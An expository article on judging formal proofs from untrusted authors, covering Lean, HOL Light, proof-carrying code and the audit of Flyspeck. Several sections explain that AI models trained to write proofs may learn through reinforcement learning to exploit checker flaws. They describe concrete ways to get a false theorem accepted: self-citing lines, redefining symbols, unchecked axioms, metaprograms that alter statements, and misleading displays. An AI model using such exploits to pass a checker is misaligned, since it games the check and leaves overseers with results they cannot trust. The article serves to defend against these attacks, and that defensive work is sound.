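# Checking formal proofs from untrusted authors

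## What a proof checker decides, and what an untrusted author can do

A formal proof is a finite text in which every line either is a permitted assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The rules concern only the shapes of formulas, so a program, called a proof checker, can check the text without using what the formulas mean. Most people who write formal proofs use a proof assistant, which combines a checker with a library of known theorems and tools that fill in routine steps. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are the best known. Mathematicians use them to check whether a long argument holds, and engineers use them to show that hardware or software meets a specification.

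For most of the subject's history, authors wanted their proofs to be correct, and the checker caught their mistakes. But when a prize, a grade or a training reward depends on the checker's answer, the author gains from any accepted file, whether or not it proves the theorem. Contestants, bounty hunters and AI models trained to write proofs are all in this position. A checker for their proofs has to be right about every file that anyone could submit, which is a much larger set than the files people tend to write.

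### A proof of five lines

A very small logic is enough to show what a checker does. Its formulas are letters (A, B, C and so on) and pairs of formulas joined by an arrow, where P → Q means "P implies Q". A formal statement is a formula that someone proposes to prove. An axiom is a formula that a proof may use without proving it, and an axiom scheme is a template that yields one axiom for every way of filling in its letters. A rule of inference permits a new line on the strength of earlier ones. The logic has two schemes, which logicians call K and S, and a single rule:

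- K: P → (Q → P)
- S: (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))
- Modus ponens: from P and P → Q, infer Q.

The statement A → A looks too obvious to need a proof, but it does not fit either template, so it needs one here.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | S with P = A, Q = A → A, R = A |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | K with P = A, Q = A → A |
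| 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | modus ponens from lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A → (A → A) | K with P = A, Q = A |
| 5 | A → A | modus ponens from lines 4 and 3 |

When the proof cites a scheme for a line, the checker puts the stated formulas into the template and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. Lines 1, 2 and 4 pass because the results match exactly. When the proof cites modus ponens from lines i and j, the checker tests whether i and j are both smaller than the number of the current line, and whether line j consists of line i, an arrow and the current line. Line 3 passes because line 1 consists of line 2, an arrow and line 3. Line 5 passes because line 3 consists of line 4, an arrow and line 5. Finally, the checker compares line 5 with the statement to be proved.

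If line 4 is changed to A → (A → B) but its justification stays the same, the checker rejects the proof, because substituting A for both P and Q in K gives A → (A → A) instead. No other substitution would work, since the first and last formulas in K must be the same. The changed line is also false when A is true and B is false, but the checker only compares symbols and never evaluates truth.

Every one of these comparisons matters. Suppose the programmer forgot to require that cited lines come earlier. An author can write the five lines with B in place of A, which proves B → B, then add B as line 6, citing modus ponens from lines 6 and 5. Line 5 is line 6, an arrow and line 6 again, so the remaining test passes and the checker accepts B, which could be any formula. The fix is to compare two integers. An honest author would hardly ever write a line that cites itself, so the gap could remain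 in the program for years without doing harm.

### Why checking is easier than finding

The checker processes each line once without searching, so in this logic its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding the proof is harder, because someone had to think of substituting A → A for Q in line 1, and infinitely many other substitutions don't lead to a proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) treats the task as a search for a witness, meaning an object p that proves the statement. A program can test any given p, but for rich enough logics no program can always determine whether a suitable p exists.

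In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 short algebraic laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and determined for every pair whether one law implies the other. When an implication holds, a theorem of Birkhoff guarantees that a finite chain of substitutions leads from one side of the implied law to the other. Anyone can check such a chain mechanically, but no algorithm decides in general whether one exists. For example, the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) forces all elements to be equal, and every known proof of this began as computer output. The project had more than fifty contributors, many of them strangers to one another. Lean checked what they sent in, so nobody had to vet the contributors or their search methods.

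For some open problems, the answer is an object that a program can test, such as a graph with a certain property. But most call for a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark that asks AI systems to settle 68 open conjectures. A program can test such a proof if it is written formally.

### From what the author types to what the kernel reads

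Nobody writes a substantial proof at the level of K and S. In Lean, the author types definitions, statements and short commands. A large program called the elaborator translates these into an explicit proof, and a much smaller program called the kernel decides whether that proof follows the rules of the logic. Many of the commands are tactics. A tactic is a metaprogram, meaning code that runs while Lean processes the file and builds pieces of the proof automatically. Authors can write their own tactics.

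According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, the kernel only checks finished proofs, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness. If the tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a computer search for infinite algebraic counterexamples, relies on the same separation between producing proofs and checking them. Its heuristics and Python code may miss a counterexample or output a file that fails to check, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

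This holds only for proofs that reach the kernel in the form the judge reads. Bolan and colleagues note that Lean gives users some freedom to add declarations without checking them, and they dealt with this by replaying everything through a checker from scratch. According to *Trust*, a chapter of the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, metaprograms need no trust once Lean has written the proof to an export file, a plain data file with no code that runs when a program reads it. Someone who skips the export is also trusting the elaborator, the parser and the rest of Lean.

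### The acceptance criterion

What a judge wants from all this machinery is a function with three inputs and a yes-or-no answer. Write s for the challenge statement, X for the list of permitted axioms and c for the certificate, the finished proof. Then accept(s, X, c) is yes exactly when

- the conclusion of c is s, symbol for symbol,
- every assumption that c uses without proof is on the list X, and
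- every other step of c follows by the fixed rules.

The judge writes s and X, and the author supplies only c. In the example, s is A → A, X contains the schemes K and S, and c is the table of five lines.

If the judge asks for A → B and the checker never compares the conclusion with s, the author can submit a proof of A → A instead. If the checker never consults X, the author can declare A → B an axiom and prove it in one line. Similar failures occur in real systems, and both are possible even with a perfect kernel, so a successful build alone is weak evidence that A → B has been proved. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a tool in which AI agents write Rocq proofs about the timing of real-time systems, does not treat an agent's claim of success or a clean compilation as evidence. A separate audit establishes that the lemma is unchanged and that the proof proves it.

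*Comparator*, a judging program from the organisation that develops Lean, implements the criterion almost exactly. When it accepts a submission, it guarantees that the theorems have the same statements as the judge's, use only permitted axioms, and pass the kernel. The permitted axioms are usually Lean's three standard ones. In LeanEval's public benchmark, *Lean Eval*, a problem counts as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the submission.

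The criterion does not cover whether s means what its readers think it means. A checker is right to accept a correct proof of a misstatement (a formal statement that means something other than what was intended). According to Bolan and colleagues, human review is the only protection against such mistakes. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI system had translated into Lean, and thought it likely that at least some of the translations were wrong. When the statement concerns a deployed system, the proof is about a model of that system, so someone must also establish that the model fits.

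### False acceptances and false refusals

A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a statement that does not follow from the permitted axioms. It is complete if it never rejects a correct certificate. (Logicians also call a logic complete when every valid statement has a proof in it, which is a different property.) Neither property implies the other, since a program that rejects every certificate is sound and one that accepts every certificate is complete.

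Any soundness failure is serious, because a checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any statement. We can show this in the example logic by adding a symbol ⊥ for "false" and a scheme E: ⊥ → P. We write ¬P, "not P", as an abbreviation for P → ⊥. If the checker has accepted both P and ¬P, modus ponens gives ⊥. An author can then prove any statement s, such as the Riemann hypothesis or its negation, in two more lines: ⊥ → s, which is an instance of E, and s, which follows by modus ponens.

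In Lean, ⊥ is a proposition called False. Bolan and colleagues describe a soundness bug as a flaw that someone could use to get a kernel-certified proof of False. They distinguish this from deriving False from contradictory assumptions, where the checker is right at every step and the mistake is in the list of assumptions X. Kernel flaws are rare, but they do happen. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), describe one that let a malicious metaprogram obtain a proof of False "or any other theorem".

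A flaw in an obscure part of the logic hardly matters if the author is honest, since someone proving a theorem about prime numbers has no reason to use that part. A hostile author can use the flaw to derive ⊥, then finish with the two lines above. The judge therefore cannot dismiss a flaw just because it is far from the theorem in question.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones in its advice on how much checking to do. An honest proof is meant to be valid. It may contain mistakes, and its metaprograms may have bugs, but it has no code that clearly serves only to get round the system. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The Lean developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

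For everyday honest work, the Lean Language Reference recommends little more than looking at the editor's check marks and listing the axioms a theorem uses. For seriously malicious proofs, it recommends separating the statement, the build and the check, but describes this as necessary only where the risk is high. An older edition gave proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as examples of high-risk settings, and the newer one adds "unaligned AI".

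Most machine-written proofs do not fit the literal definition of "malicious" well, because a model asked for a proof usually tries to write one. The better argument for classifying them as malicious is based on how models learn. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a proposal on the Lean community's forum, did not expect a devious plan, but thought a model could learn to exploit a flaw through reinforcement learning. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a model that tries millions of things may hit a flaw by accident and then learn to use it again. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a project in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, also does not assume targeted malice, but requires the design to hold against an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing.

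Reviewing a proof is a weaker reason to take it out of the malicious class than the word "unreviewed" suggests. Rute worried about proofs that end in one call to a powerful tactic, because a reader would have little chance of telling whether the call succeeded through a bug or because the automation is very good.

### What the author can do, and what the judge must do about it

The author controls every byte of the certificate and may ignore the required format. The judge therefore has to fix the rules and the format in advance and reject anything unexpected, such as a reference to line 9 of a five-line proof or a formula that breaks off halfway. Not every tool does this. The Lean Language Reference warns that lean4checker, a program that replays Lean's compiled proof files, does not validate the format of those files, so an attacker could craft an invalid one. A strict judge will sometimes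 reject a valid proof over a harmless irregularity, but the author can correct the file and resubmit it.

Metaprograms give the author more power, because they can run code on the judge's machine before any check has taken place. That code could alter the challenge statement, the checker or the recorded verdict. Lean's instructions for Comparator therefore assume that the judge has never compiled the submission before, since even one earlier run might have changed the challenge statement. The judge needs to run the author's code where it can't write to anything that affects the verdict, and let only data out. Adamczewski and Bloom use two containers without network access, one for the AI and one for judging, and pass only the proof's source text between them. The submission then compiles inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, and the verdict comes from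 outside it. *ProofStudio* (2026), a web service that runs five proof assistants, puts each one in a virtual machine with no network interface, though nobody has formally verified that isolation. Honest proofs that call an outside solver during the build fail under such rules, but their authors can run the solver on their own machines and submit what it found.

An author can also keep the statement's symbols but change what they mean. In the example logic, ¬A abbreviates A → ⊥. If the author may redefine ¬A as A → A, the five-line proof becomes a proof of "¬A". In Rute's Lean version, a file makes "+" on the natural numbers mean multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this, since 1 × 0 is 0. The ordinary build passed, the listing of axioms revealed no problem, and Lean still displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The missing check was a comparison with an independent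 copy of the statement. The judge must fix the statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and compare all of them with the submission. Rute also foresaw that Lean may translate the same text into two forms that are equivalent but not identical, in which case a strict comparison would reject the second.

A certificate may also take too much time or memory to check. In the example logic each line takes one quick comparison, but the kernels of modern proof assistants also evaluate functions, so checking a short proof can require an enormous calculation. The judge sets limits on time and memory and must make sure that hitting a limit counts as a refusal. A script that treats a crashed checker as "no error found" will wrongly accept a proof when the checker runs out of time or memory. The limits will also lead the judge to refuse a few valid proofs that are large.

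Lean and most of its checkers are public, so the author can read the checker's source code. A judge must therefore not rely on the author not knowing how it works. Filters that search the submitted text for forbidden words are a weak main defence, because an author who has seen the list can look for another way to write the same thing. *ProofStudio* screens commands and imports in this way, but in addition to using virtual machines. Conditions on the finished proof are more robust because they do not depend on how the author produced it.

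Lastly, the author can try again. If a random submission hits a flaw with probability one in a million, then a million independent submissions hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. A checker that is right 99.9999 percent of the time would therefore be excellent for honest users but useless against a training run that makes millions of submissions. The judge should start every submission from a clean copy of the environment, so that nothing carries over from earlier attempts. Quotas and similar rules save computing time and slow a search down, but they do not remove the flaw it would find. For example, under the terms in LeanEval's *Submit*, each owner may have at most four active submissions, and an exact resubmission returns the old receipt instead of starting a new run.

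All these defences refuse some good proofs, and checker designers accept that. Rute asked for a tool that might give a few false negatives but no false positives. Philipp says that refusing a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". They accept these refusals because they are easier to discover and correct than false acceptances. An author whose valid proof is refused still has the proof and a motive to complain, and can rewrite it or ask for higher limits. After a false acceptance, the author has no reason to speak up and nobody else has a reason to look, while other proofs may start to build on the result.

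After scoring Claude Opus 4.8 with one checker, Adamczewski ran all its submissions through Comparator as well. Comparator confirmed two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because it ran out of resources. It also rejected submissions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, so overall the model's score fell from 147 to 144 of the 492 conjectures. Losing two theorems out of nearly 150 to resource limits is a small error, and a second run can recover both. It would matter more in a comparison between models if one model's proofs hit those limits more often than another's.

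### The trusted base: fixed and small

Every judge has a trusted base, the set of things that must work correctly for an acceptance to be believable. Adamczewski and Bloom list the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. *Trace-Tree Magmas* names the kernel, the official statement and the permitted axioms. The chapter *Trust* goes down to the operating system, the firmware and the hardware. The lists differ partly because some count only what could make a false statement look proved within the logic, while others include anything that could make the machine print the wrong verdict. The operating system is a direct worry when the author is untrusted, because the author's code runs on it, whereas an honest author leaves only the remote risk of random faults.

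Designers want the trusted base to be both small and fixed, two properties that are easy to confuse. A small base has fewer places where an error could occur, and people can read all of it, write a second version to compare with the first, or even prove it correct. It helps that a checker does not search for proofs, which Philipp credits with making certain checkers small enough to verify. A fixed base is one that the submission can neither change nor extend, so an earlier audit still applies to each new file. The checker for the example logic would take only a few dozen lines of code, but it would be worthless if it read its axiom schemes from the author's file.

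A trusted base can also be large but fixed. Lean offers a shortcut for proofs that rest on long calculations, in which a compiled program does the calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This adds the whole Lean compiler to the trusted base. When a well-tested tactic uses the shortcut in a set way, the Lean Language Reference describes the base as larger "but still fixed and vetted". When any author may use it freely, the base also includes every annotation, in every library the proof draws on, that replaces a definition with faster compiled code. An untrusted author can write such annotations, so the base grows with the submission, and no earlier audit covers the new part. Adamczewski and Bloom reject all proofs that use the shortcut, including honest ones, because it leaves an extra axiom in the finished proof that is not one of the three they permit.

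## 1967 to 2016: small checkers, hostile code and misleading displays

Programs that check proofs are almost as old as interactive computing. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* mentions a 1967 effort by Bledsoe and Gilbert, which grew out of an interest in formalizing the already very formal proofs in A. P. Morse's *Set Theory*. Two designs from 1967 and the following decade still shape most proof assistants. Both keep the trusted base small, but they require quite different things of a judge who does not trust the author.

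### A stored proof or a protected type

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work in 1967 on Automath, a language for writing mathematics out in full, with every definition, statement and proof in one text. A checking program reads the text and tests each line against the lines before it. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting produced an Automath translation of the whole of Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which constructs the real numbers from the natural numbers. About twenty years later Freek Wiedijk wrote a new checker in C to restore a damaged copy of the translation. It checked the whole book in 0.6 seconds on a 1 GHz machine. He didn't need the original program because the proof was stored as text in a documented language.

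The name "de Bruijn criterion" comes from this property. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Wiedijk's definition. A proof may take up several megabytes, but the program that verifies it can be small, because it only has to check whether the proof follows a small number of logical rules. Anyone who doubts the result can run their own checker.

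Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, does without the stored proof. An earlier version had kept whole proofs in memory, which limited how long they could be. In the new version, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in a programming language called ML. Only a few functions in the kernel can create a value of that type. For the example logic of the previous section there would be three:

- K(P, Q) returns the theorem P → (Q → P).
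- S(P, Q, R) returns the theorem (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R)).
- MP(t, u) returns the theorem Q if t is a theorem P and u is the theorem P → Q. Otherwise it stops with an error.

The five-line proof of A → A then becomes a single expression:

MP(K(A, A), MP(K(A, A → A), S(A, A → A, A)))

Running it yields a theorem that contains the formula A → A but no record of its proof. The ML compiler rejects any code elsewhere in the program that tries to make a theorem without calling these functions. Users can therefore write tactics of any length and quality, since each one has to end in calls to the kernel. A step also cannot cite itself, as a line did in the previous section, because a theorem must exist before a program can pass it to MP, so no check on line numbers is needed.

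### What each design asks a judge to trust

An Automath author submits data, so the judge has to trust the checker, the machine it runs on and the code that reads the file, but does not run any of the author's programs. In LCF, the author submits a program that runs in the same process as the kernel. The judge must then also trust that the programming language protects the theorem type, and that nothing the program did earlier has changed what the judge sees later.

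In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, a 2016 study of how much a sceptic should believe about large formal proofs, Adams tested this assumption on HOL Light. HOL Light's kernel is unusually good. It has about 900 lines and implements a simple, well-studied logic, and John Harrison had formally verified its deductive system. Adams nevertheless described several ways to obtain a false theorem. Two relied on OCaml, the dialect of ML in which HOL Light is written. OCaml then let programs change a piece of text in place, and the kernel did not keep private copies of its constants' names, so a script could alter a name inside a theorem the kernel had already proved. OCaml also has an undocumented function that makes the compiler treat a value as if it had any type, including "theorem". A script could also load its own version of the kernel, or of the code that displays theorems, under the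 original name, and nothing in HOL Light's LCF-style design prevented this.

Copying the text fixes the first of these problems. The judge can avoid the function that changes types by using a language without one, such as the Standard ML dialect in which Isabelle is written. Adams considers it practically impossible to stop users from replacing components when they can extend the system with their own code, unless the programming language prevents it.

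An honest author would rarely run into any of this, though Adams thought a badly written proof routine might by accident. Harrison's verification doesn't help a judge much against a hostile author, because it covers the rules of inference and the attacks bypass them.

Kernel size is also an incomplete guide, as a comparison of Adams's line counts suggests:

| System | Logical core (lines) | Core including reading and printing of formulas (lines) |
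| --- | --- | --- |
| HOL Light | 900 | 2,300 |
| HOL Zero | 1,250 | 3,900 |
| Isabelle2014 | hard to delimit | about 18,000 |
| Coq 8.4 (now Rocq) | 11,500 of OCaml, 1,600 of C | 45,000 of OCaml, 1,600 of C |

The loopholes above are in HOL Light, which has the smallest core in the table. But a larger core leaves more room for mistakes in the logic itself. Users found several inconsistencies in Coq 8.4, including one in its treatment of data types with more than 255 constructors. In Isabelle, Ondřej Kunčar found a contradiction in code that the developers had already changed to remove an earlier one.

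Coq combines the two designs. It has an LCF-style kernel, but it also saves its proofs to files that a separate program, Coqchk, can check. Adams was only partly satisfied with Coqchk. The saved proofs leave out steps that Coq's kernel performs automatically, so Coqchk has to redo them, and it needs 4,500 lines of its own code plus over 3,000 that it shares with Coq. It also printed the names of the theorems it had checked but could not show their statements, so a judge could learn that a theorem named `riemann_hypothesis` had a valid proof without learning what had been proved.

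### Is it a proof, and of what?

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack 1997, published in an Oxford University Press book in 1998) is about the difference between a valid proof and a proof of the intended theorem. Pollack imagines receiving computer files from someone who says they contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is far too long to read. How could the files give anyone a reason to believe the theorem?

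He splits the problem into two questions. "Is it a theorem?" asks whether the files contain a correct derivation in the stated logic. This is a formal question, so a machine can answer it, and the recipient can choose the machine. The sender's tool writes out the complete derivation, and a simple checker goes through it. Instead of understanding the proof, the recipient has to understand the checker, which is usually much shorter. (Usually, because J Moore, an author of the theorem prover NQTHM, once remarked that for a long time its code was longer than all the proofs anyone had done with it. It would have been quicker to read the proofs.)

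To answer "What theorem is it?", the recipient has to decide whether the formal statement the sender proved matches the intended theorem. No program can settle this, because the intended theorem is an informal idea. Pollack observed that the recipient needs to read only the statement, any assumptions that remain unproved, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or through other definitions. The recipient can skip the lemmas and the definitions that occur only inside the proof, because the checker has already made sure that the proof uses them correctly.

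If the author writes the statement as well as the proof, the judge has to do this reading after the files arrive, and has to trust a tool to find all the relevant definitions and print them correctly.

Pollack was replying in part to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that people can only believe machine-checked proofs blindly or not at all, because such proofs never go through the discussion by which mathematicians come to accept a theorem. He agreed that this discussion matters, but thought formal proofs could have an equivalent, in which many people recheck the same derivation with checkers they have read or written themselves.

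Two of Pollack's side remarks apply to hostile authors, though they were not his subject. The first concerns proof methods that use random choices and allow a small, known probability of error. A reader who makes the random choices may believe the result, but a written record of someone else's choices is worthless because that person may have chosen the outcomes. In the second, he rejected a proposal that a proof tool should attach a cryptographic signature to each theorem it has checked, arguing that a checker should accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it. With a signature, the reader would have to trust whoever holds the key.

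His advice on making proofs practical to check also shifts work from the judge to the author. In some logics, the checker may have to determine whether two expressions compute to the same value just to verify a single step, which can take impractically long. The author's tool must have already found a way to do this, so it can record the steps for the checker to follow. The author can also choose a proof that is easier to check. For example, the Ackermann function, ack, grows so fast that nobody can prove ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by computing ack(100). But the equation is a special case of n − n = 0, which has a very short proof for all n.

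Trusting a checker also means trusting the machine that runs it. One can compile the same checker with different compilers and run it on different computers, and Pollack found it "incredible" that independent platforms would agree on a wrong answer by mistake. But an error in the checker would recur on all of them, so a separately written checker gives more assurance than another computer. Pollack was less hopeful about proving all the software and hardware correct, since someone would have to check that proof too, with a checker they already trusted. In a footnote he allowed that a computer simple enough for a person to understand completely might avoid this circularity.

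### Proof-carrying code: the host writes the statement

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a system designed to accept proofs from strangers. A host, such as an operating system, runs programs written by others, such as filters that inspect network packets. Checking every memory access while a program runs would make it slow, and a digital signature would only identify who wrote it. The host instead requires a proof that the program is safe.

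The host begins by publishing a safety policy. Suppose it gives the program an array a of n bytes, and the policy is that the program may read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n. A stranger sends this program:

1. If n < 8, return 0.
2. Set i to n − 4.
3. Return a[i].

Next, the host works backwards through the program to derive the condition to be proved. Line 3 is safe if 0 ≤ i < n. Line 2 sets i to n − 4, so before line 2 the condition is 0 ≤ n − 4 < n. Execution gets past line 1 only if n is at least 8. The complete condition is that for every n ≥ 0, if n ≥ 8, then 0 ≤ n − 4 < n. The stranger has done the same calculation in advance and attached a proof. The host checks the proof against the condition that it derived itself, and if the proof passes, it runs the program at full speed.

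If someone replaces the 8 in line 1 with a 2, the host derives a different condition, which is false for n = 2 and n = 3. The old proof does not prove this condition, and no valid proof of it exists. If the code contains a loop, the stranger must also supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. The host extends the condition to require that the invariant holds when the loop begins and that each round preserves it, so the stranger cannot prove the condition if the invariant is false.

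In terms of the acceptance criterion, the host computes s, fixes X and receives only c. The stranger influences s by choosing the program, but gains no advantage from this because s is a statement about that program. Pollack's second question also becomes much easier, because people need to study the policy only once for all programs. The proof covers only what the policy requires, so a useless filter that always returns 0 can still be proved safe.

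The weak point is the code that derives the condition. Suppose it treats numbers as ordinary integers, but the machine uses 32-bit arithmetic, in which sums that reach 2³² start again from 0. A program tests whether i + 4 ≤ n and then reads a[i]. For non-negative integers this is safe, because i + 4 ≤ n implies i < n. On the machine, i = 2³² − 4 gives i + 4 = 0, which passes the test although i is far outside the array. The host would then accept a correct proof for an unsafe program. The condition has to follow the machine's arithmetic, and the host has to get this right for every instruction. A hostile author could also prove a false condition if one of the rules that the host allows in proofs is wrong, just as with a flaw in the logic.

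Andrew Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) removes both from the trusted base. The host keeps a general-purpose logic with a few axioms, a checker, and a definition in that logic of what each machine instruction does. The definition describes execution as a series of steps from one state of the machine to the next, and leaves out the steps that the policy forbids. Reading outside the array, for instance, has no next state. A program is then safe if every state it can reach has a next state:

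safe(x) means: for every y that can be reached from x, there is a z such that the machine can step from y to z.

The stranger has to prove this statement from the definitions. They can still derive conditions by working backwards, and can still use convenient rules about types or memory, but they must prove that each method is justified. A wrong rule has no proof, so it can do no harm. The price is much more work for the people who write the proofs, since they have to establish everything that Necula's host took for granted. Some trust also remains, because the definition of the instructions has to match the real processor and the checker has to be correct. (The later Metamath Zero project applies the same treatment to the checker's own machine code.)

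### True theorems that read as false ones

In Necula's scheme no person reads the statement of each theorem. When a person does read it, the program that displays it becomes part of the trusted base. Pollack had complained that people often overlook this with LCF-style systems and treat the kernel as the only critical part. The kernel works on a formula as a tree of symbols, but the reader sees a line of text. Without a clear relation between the two, the reader can't tell from the kernel's verdict whether the statement on the screen has been proved.

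Wiedijk named the resulting failure "Pollack-inconsistency" in a paper of 2012. A system is Pollack-inconsistent if it can print a true theorem in such a way that the text reads as a false one. The example logic can show how. Suppose it accepts any text as the name of a letter, and an author calls one letter "B → C". Write q for this letter. The formula

(A → (q → D)) → ((A → q) → (A → D))

is an instance of scheme S, so the checker is right to accept it. On the screen it appears as

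(A → (B → C → D)) → ((A → B → C) → (A → D))

By convention, readers take B → C → D to mean B → (C → D). On that reading, the formula is false when A is true and B, C and D are false. The kernel worked correctly and the printer copied the name exactly, but nothing checked that the name could not be confused with a formula.

For the same reason, HOL Light could produce a theorem that seemed to mean that some number equals every number. It also never displayed types, so, as Adams points out, a theorem about a type with a single element could look like a general law. For example, x = y is true for all x and y in such a type, but a reader who can't see the type could think it is true for every type. The displays of Isabelle, Coq and Mizar also had ambiguities.

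A system can test for this mechanically by printing the formula, reading its own output back in and comparing the result with the original. In the example, it would get back a formula with the separate letters B and C in place of q, so the comparison would fail, and the system could then print the name in quotation marks. Kubota, who built a small checker called R0, had it print and reread entire proofs twice.

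Adams replied to Kubota on the Isabelle mailing list that passing this test is not enough. If the printer swaps "true" and "false" and the parser does the same, every formula survives the round trip but the reader is still misled. Adams called the missing property faithfulness. Because the two errors cancel out, no comparison inside the system will find them, so someone has to inspect the code or compare its output with another program's. Kubota thought that probably only the displays of less interactive systems, such as HOL Zero or R0, could withstand a malicious user.

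A judge who has their own challenge statement can avoid the printer by comparing that statement and the proved one as trees. The judge still relies on the parser to turn their text into a tree, so they should parse the statement before any of the author's code runs.

### HOL Zero and the audit of Flyspeck

Mark Adams built HOL Zero to check proofs produced in other systems, and presented it in *Introducing HOL Zero* (Adams, 2010). It offers little help with finding proofs, but its source code is meant to be easy to review, it can list all its axioms and definitions on request, and it prints enough type information to make every formula unambiguous. Like HOL Light, it is written in OCaml, but it copies text where HOL Light did not. Adams offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or its display, and published the flaws that people reported. As of 2016, the most recent dated from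 2011. Because $100 is a small incentive, the lack of later reports is only weak evidence that no flaws remained. HOL Zero still could not stop a user's code from replacing its trusted components, so it is safest when it reads proofs as data.

Adams most wanted to check Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of computer code. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Arthan (2014), in *formal proofs*, quotes the journal editor's explanation that the referees had "run out of energy". In January 2003, Hales announced a project to formalize the proof (*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*,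 2017), and Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) declared it complete on 10 August 2014.

Flyspeck is a good test case because its organisers paid for proofs. Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas, put a cash bounty on each and considered contributions from anyone. He reran every submitted script before adding it to the project. According to Adams, a script could contain anything, provided that it added no axioms and produced the agreed theorem under the agreed name. The scripts were OCaml programs running in HOL Light, so contributors could use all the loopholes described above, and the bounties gave them a financial motive. Adams did not accuse anyone of doing so, but he argued that an auditor should assume malicious intent, because estimates of how likely a mistake is to happen by accident don't apply to someone making it on purpose.

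His audit has three stages, in a fixed order:

1. Run the original project and identify its final theorem. This establishes that the files really do produce the theorem.
2. Export the individual proof steps as data and replay them in a trusted system. The authors' programs do not run there.
3. Inspect the trusted system at the end: its display settings, then its axioms, then the final theorem and every definition on which it depends.

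The auditor checks the display settings before the formulas because the settings affect how the formulas should be read. If an author has changed which of two symbols binds more tightly, the same line of text stands for a different formula. Inspecting the final state also means the auditor doesn't have to read the scripts, which came to around 450,000 lines for the main text alone.

Adams did this for the main text, which has about 1.3 billion elementary inference steps. Running the scripts took 3.5 hours, and running them again while recording every step took about 7 hours. The recorded proof took up 159 megabytes when compressed. HOL Zero replayed it in around 6 hours, and a version of HOL Light that reads proofs as data replayed it in just over 30 minutes. At least for this proof, the storage Milner had wanted to avoid was no longer a serious obstacle.

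Both systems arrived at the same final theorem as the original project, and neither acquired any new axioms. The theorem says that the Kepler conjecture follows from three results that other parts of Flyspeck establish. Adams then compared the formal conjecture with the informal one. In the formal version, V is a set of points, the centres of spheres of radius 1. V is a packing if any two different points are at least 2 apart. For every packing V there has to be a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

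N(r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²,

where N(r) is the number of points of V inside a ball of radius r.

A short calculation turns this inequality into a bound on density. Each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4πr³/3, so the spheres fill a fraction N(r)/r³ of the ball. Dividing the inequality by r³ shows that this fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r tends to 0 as the ball grows. Some spheres with centres inside the ball stick out of it, but their number grows only like r², so they make no difference in the limit.

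The result also depends on the definitions of "ball", "distance" and "number of points". If the last of these gave 0 for every set, the inequality would be trivially true and the proof worthless. Adams showed how the review would continue through these definitions without completing it. So he found nothing wrong, but in a partial audit of one of the project's four parts. He also pointed out that it could not count as independent, because he had been involved in Flyspeck himself. (The project's credits list him as one of its managers.)

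Adams also set a puzzle for his readers. Early in the paper he prints an extract from a Flyspeck script, and some pages later he reveals that he had changed an exponent in it from 2 to 4. The change made the lemma false, but HOL Light had still proved it. A short addition to the script exploited a helper function in one of the project's own support files, which returned a value without checking its type. The function's name occurred more than 30 times elsewhere in the scripts with an unrelated meaning, so even a reader who knew about the function could easily have missed this use. The export stage would have caught the change. The trick depended on HOL Light accepting a value of another type as a theorem, which fails in the version of HOL Light that records proof steps, so the altered script would not have built there.

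The rest of Flyspeck would be harder to audit. The part that proves about 23,000 inequalities takes around 5,000 hours of computing across some 600 HOL Light sessions, and the classification of certain graphs was done in Isabelle. When a proof spans several sessions, a term may have one definition in the session that proves a result and a different one in the session that uses it. Flyspeck has a routine that looks for such conflicts, but Adams would have preferred to replay everything in a single session, where these conflicts cannot occur.

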